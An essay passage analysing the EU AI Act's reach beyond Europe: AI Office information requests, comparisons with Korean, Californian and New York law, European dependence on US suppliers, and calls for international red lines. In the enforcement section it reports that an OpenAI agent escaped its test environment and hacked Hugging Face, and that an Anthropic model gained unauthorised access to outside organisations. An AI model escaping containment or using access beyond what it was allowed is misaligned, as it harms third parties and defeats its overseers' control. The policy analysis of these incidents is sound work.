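The evidence is thinner for the safety duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign, and xAI said in July 2025 that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. A signature does not show that a company has changed how it works, and many of these companies had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, more than a year before the Code came out. Even a new framework that cites the Code would be weak evidence, since a lab can add a reference to a policy it would have followed anyway.

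Stronger evidence would be a lab making its framework stricter because of the EU. Such a change might appear in a "marginal-risk" clause, in which a lab says it may consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors have begun to do so. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with safeguards on evidence and procedure. If a lab then narrowed the clause in a framework it uses worldwide, EU law would affect which models it releases in every country. The AI Office's advice alone is not evidence that any lab has done this.

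The Thomson Reuters Foundation has much broader data, from a sample of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. The Brussels Times reports that nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, and that more of these are in the United States than in any other country. But the article's author concedes that "influence is not the same as impact", and a US bank with customers in Frankfurt may mention the Act simply because it has to obey it there. The article also doesn't say how many of the 3,000 companies cite the Act, so the group that does could be small. To find a change in practice, researchers would need to compare what a company did before and after the Act, and check whether it does the same for customers outside Europe.

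### The AI Office's first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, later said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one subject of the requests was whether these companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

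Two incidents that summer had made this question urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the Commission's inquiries into the two labs. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and then sent its requests.

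This supports Moës's preference for binding rules. Under a voluntary commitment, the companies could have decided for themselves that they had disclosed enough, but the Commission can fine them if they refuse a formal request.

This would become a Brussels effect only if OpenAI or Anthropic changed how it contains its agents during tests. Any such change would probably be worldwide, since a lab has little reason to run safer tests only for the European version of a model. But it would be hard to show that EU law was the cause, because legal pressure in the US also gives both labs good reasons to improve their security. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach, and that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from both labs.

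The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to that work. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if it escapes during development. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

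Scannell's reading of the text is better for a model that nobody has yet offered for sale. Harming someone in Europe is different from placing a product on the European market, even though an unreleased model may do a business in Berlin the same damage as a released one. The Commission has a stronger case when the model is also on sale in the EU, because Article 55 covers risks that come from developing it. If the EU's courts accept Scannell's view, the AI Office will have little power over experiments on unreleased models, which can be more capable than anything a lab sells.

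The week before the Euronews report, experts from the Scientific Panel met Virkkunen and warned her that leading labs were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate, and that many incidents might be going unreported. If the experts were right, the Act had not yet made the labs' safety practices adequate in Europe or elsewhere, though the Commission had been able to enforce it against the labs for only about two months.

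### US control over what reaches Europe

Before the Commission had enforcement powers, it depended on the labs' goodwill to see their newest models. OpenAI offered it access to one, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Mythos model, reportedly because of short notice. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, after months of requests. The prospect of compulsion or OpenAI's example may have persuaded the company. Giving the EU access did not require Anthropic to change the model for users elsewhere.

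Bradford's conditions also assume that a company can choose whether to sell in Europe. In June 2026, a US order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. EU law can impose duties on a lab that sells in Europe, but it cannot make the lab supply a model that the US government bars it from exporting. The order did not shut Anthropic out of Europe permanently, since the company's marking policy covers models launched in the EU from August. But while such a restriction lasts, a lab has no European sales of the model to protect, so the EU market gives it no reason to follow EU rules for that model.

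The US government can also make it costly for the EU to enforce its rules. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under the Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on large technology platforms, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. Tariffs on European exports could cost the EU far more than it would collect by fining a lab $500 million. If the labs expect the Commission to hold back to avoid tariffs, they have less reason to change how they work, even in Europe.

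## Whether other countries follow the EU, and what gives Europe a say

EU rules could also spread through the de jure effect, in which other governments write the same duties into their own laws. A lab that hoped to outlast one regulator would then face several. Hardly any government has adopted such duties for general-purpose models.

### One follower among seventeen

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of twenty "middle powers", the paper's term for jurisdictions that are influential as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier lab. They include Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the EU itself. The review covers texts published up to 30 July 2026, and the researchers found 101 that dealt with general-purpose AI or its particular risks. From these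 they extracted every provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea had a law in force that required providers across the economy to assess these risks. The twenty include the EU, France and Germany, so South Korea is the only one of the seventeen jurisdictions outside the EU with such a duty.

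Korea's law, like the EU's, uses a capability threshold to pick out models and lets the authorities designate others. But it names no catastrophic risks, such as loss of control or biological weapons. A frontier lab would barely notice its fines, which are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), according to Anda Bologa's article for the think tank CEPA. It is also unclear how much testing the law requires. Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU obliges developers to evaluate their models, but in their detailed findings they count one Korean article as such a duty.

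Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose duties on providers, but none has passed. One expert told the researchers that the Chilean government had modelled its bill closely on the AI Act, and that companies, academics and civil society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

Countries that have borrowed from the AI Act have mostly taken its category of high-risk uses and left out its rules on general-purpose models. Bologa named only Canada and Brazil as drafting frameworks similar to the Act, and the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025. Peru has passed laws that echo the Act, but Schwab and colleagues found no definition of general-purpose AI in them and no duty to evaluate models. Norway is adopting the Act itself, but this isn't the Brussels effect, because it is doing so under a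 treaty as a member of the European Economic Area.

Bologa's explanations include the Act's complexity and the cost of compliance for start-ups. Cost is a weak reason to reject Article 55, because a middle power by definition has no frontier lab of its own that would bear it. Chile may doubt that it could enforce such duties against a company in California.

The study is somewhat tilted towards the EU. The researchers built their framework partly from the AI Act, and one of the five, Caio Machado, works at The Future Society. So it's unsurprising that the EU has the most complete coverage, but the tilt doesn't explain why so few other governments have passed binding rules.

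### American laws on the same companies

Laws in the United States matter more because most of the leading labs are there. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Central duty | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and keep it secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
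| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws push companies to plan for the most serious dangers and to report serious incidents to a public body. The state laws rely mainly on public disclosure, while Article 55 requires companies to test their models. The EU's definition of systemic risk is also broader, since it includes harm to fundamental rights. California's threshold for "catastrophic risk" is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

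California goes further than the EU by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of their models. The AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, so lawyers dispute whether it covers agents that escape during testing.

There is little sign that the drafters of either state law copied the EU. SB 53's opening findings refer to a working group of experts that California's governor convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Schwab and colleagues note that California's two central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct EU counterpart. New York's governor presented the RAISE Act as building on California's law. The shared idea of a safety framework probably comes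 from the labs, which had promised in Seoul to publish such frameworks before any of these laws applied to them.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which the EU does not require. If it passed, American labs would face a stricter rule at home than in Europe, and EU rules would add less to what those labs already had to do.

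President Trump is an obstacle to AI regulation in the United States. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although earlier that month he had told reporters he didn't mind guardrails. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's midterm elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. To pass a law regulating AI, they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

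### Product safety as an export

Some critics think wider copying of the AI Act would do harm. In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the EU based the Act on its product-safety law, which protects fundamental rights poorly, so its spread could work against the values the EU wants to promote. Product-safety law sets technical requirements that goods must meet before sale. This suits a lift, whose dangers engineers can measure, better than a hiring system that treats some applicants unfairly. Inside the EU, laws on data protection and discrimination partly make up for this, but a country that copied only the AI Act might have no similar laws.

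The objection is weaker against the duties that matter most to Moës, because whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is closer to a question that safety testing can answer. But Article 55 depends on a model being placed on the market, so a country that copied it word for word would also copy the doubt about whether it covers what happens inside a lab before release.

### Pressure on the EU to soften its own law

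Companies and the US government may also influence what the EU is willing to enforce. The main evidence is the July 2026 amendments, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Before the vote, Amnesty International and other rights groups asked lawmakers to reject the text, saying it would weaken the Act and embolden industry lobbying. In November 2025, civil society groups had already warned the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner that technology companies were lobbying much harder while the groups' own funding was in crisis.

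These groups opposed the changes, so their account is one-sided. The Commission said it was delaying because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was a real problem, but lobbying may also have been a cause. Both European and American companies wanted relief.

The amendments left the duties in Articles 53 and 55 unchanged but, as Schwab and colleagues point out, removed one power over general-purpose models. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice "general validity", which would have extended it to companies that did not sign, such as Meta. The loss is modest because the Act's own duties still apply, but it makes the Code's detailed commitments easier to avoid.

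### Regulation as bargaining power

Moës thinks this kind of retreat is a strategic mistake. In an August 2026 interview, World Summit AI's *Europe's Real AI Sovereignty Playbook*, he criticised people who reduce sovereignty to competitiveness and competitiveness to deregulation. For him, sovereignty means "keeping the ability to set our own terms", and does not require Europe to build everything itself.

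He and five co-authors set out the longer argument in an April 2026 paper, *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, which gave The Innovator's article its title. The gifts are the data centres, model access and partnerships that foreign companies offer Europe. They help at first, but Europe may later find it hard to manage without them.

The paper divides sovereignty into five "pillars": economic competitiveness, resilience, security and defence, European values, and foreign relations. A policy can strengthen one and weaken another. Opening health records to AI developers, for example, might help European companies build better models while reducing privacy and giving foreign actors a new way in.

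The co-authors then break frontier AI down into 26 components in five layers, so that policymakers can see where Europe depends on others. The layers, as The Innovator describes them, are:

- basic resources such as electricity, water and minerals;
- hardware, from chip design to the machines that make chips;
- software, including the models themselves;
- data, including what companies learn from people using their models;
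- the surrounding conditions, such as skilled workers, finance and governance.

Europe is weak in most of them. The EU has 4.8% of the world's supercomputer performance, compared with 74.4% for the United States. It has about 15% of the capacity in the largest data centres, compared with 54% for the United States, and three American companies hold around 65% of the EU cloud market. European industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry in 2023. The main exception is ASML, a Dutch company with about 78% of world revenue from lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

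This breakdown helps show the limits of a popular policy, the Commission's plan to build "AI Gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, with €10 billion of public money. If they run on American chips and cloud software, Europe will have more computing power but still depend on the same suppliers.

The co-authors treat regulation as one of the few means of control that Europe already has. According to The Innovator, they argue that it reclaims some control over how the technology develops and how companies make money from it, and that aggressive deregulation would weaken the tools behind the EU's standard-setting and bargaining power. Their argument is close to a case for the Brussels effect, but they are mainly concerned with Europe's freedom to decide for itself. Unlike a contract, a law also sets the same conditions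 for every supplier at once.

### Setting terms for suppliers Europe depends on

A threat to exclude a supplier works only if the supplier has more to lose than the customer. If European hospitals, banks and ministries run on American models, withdrawing one would hurt them as well as the lab, and the AI Office would have a strong reason not to order a withdrawal. Dependence also gives Washington power over Europe. Moës asked the audience at World Summit AI to imagine a vendor or foreign government that changes the terms or the price, or cuts off access. The US order in June restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models had already shown that this could happen.

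To reduce the imbalance, he wants Europe to form alliances with other middle powers on critical components, perhaps with Japan on chips, and to prepare for a sudden loss of access to American or Chinese technology. This is in addition to the joint purchasing he recommended in May. He advises organisations to keep an openly released model ready as a fallback, even if it is worse at some tasks, and to review such plans every two to three months. He also wants governments to examine foreign ownership of computing infrastructure as carefully as foreign ownership of electricity grids.

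Joint purchasing is the most practical of these, because it needs neither a new law nor a European frontier model. Japan already uses government contracts in a similar way. Schwab and colleagues report that its 2026 guidelines require companies that sell generative AI to the government to pass checks before release and again after a major update. But a company can refuse the contract, and a government that badly needs the best model may drop its conditions before the company accepts them.

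Moës's proposal for alliances is more ambitious. He told The Innovator that Europe should try to "co-shape the alternative to the U.S. and China together" with other affected countries, rather than pretend to be the alternative itself. To World Summit AI he described "an international network with an EU hub", which would give a supplier or a government much to lose by shutting its members out.

A larger group of buyers would be harder to ignore, but it would still lack a frontier model. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the computing threshold they use to define the frontier. Europe could withhold ASML's most advanced machines, but the chipmakers that use them include companies in Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would also hurt countries that Europe would want in the network. Potential allies may not want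 the EU at the hub, especially those that have declined to copy its law.

Europe 2031, a fictional scenario about Europe falling behind in AI, recommends a different bargain. Europe would let large US cloud companies help build data centres there in return for guarantees of access, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. That would bring computing power sooner than an alliance could. But the bargain is also close to the kind of gift Moës and his co-authors warn about, and a company's guarantee offers little protection if its own government forbids it to deliver. Moës's fallback plans are a better answer to a sudden cut-off, but they would preserve only basic services and wouldn't give Europe much influence over how American labs build their next models.

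### International agreements

An agreement between governments would not depend on Europe's market. In September 2025, The Future Society helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on verifiable bans on the most dangerous AI uses and capabilities. According to the campaign, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed, including ten Nobel laureates. With less than a month to go, governments have not reached such an agreement.

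Existing national laws offer little to build on. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, but few dealt with loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 did not specify how to detect a breach.

Governments have moved closer to the idea of binding rules. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). At the same time, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked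 teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Moës had said much the same about the promises made at Bletchley three years earlier.

That month The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. As Uuk summarises it, they asked for full enforcement of the AI Act, including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what providers declare about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. And they asked the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

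Moës's organisation produced both the red lines call and the letter with others, so they are not necessarily his personal statements. Uuk names The Future Society among the letter's backers but does not name him. This matters because the letter calls for tougher action by the AI Office, which Moës advises as vice-chair of the Scientific Panel. The 2026 interviews are in his own words, and he shares responsibility for *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* with five others.

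Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that governments needed to set up a global tech stability board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The proposed name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That body coordinates national financial regulators but cannot bind them. A similar board for AI could help governments compare tests and share incident reports, but each country would still need its own law to make a lab comply.
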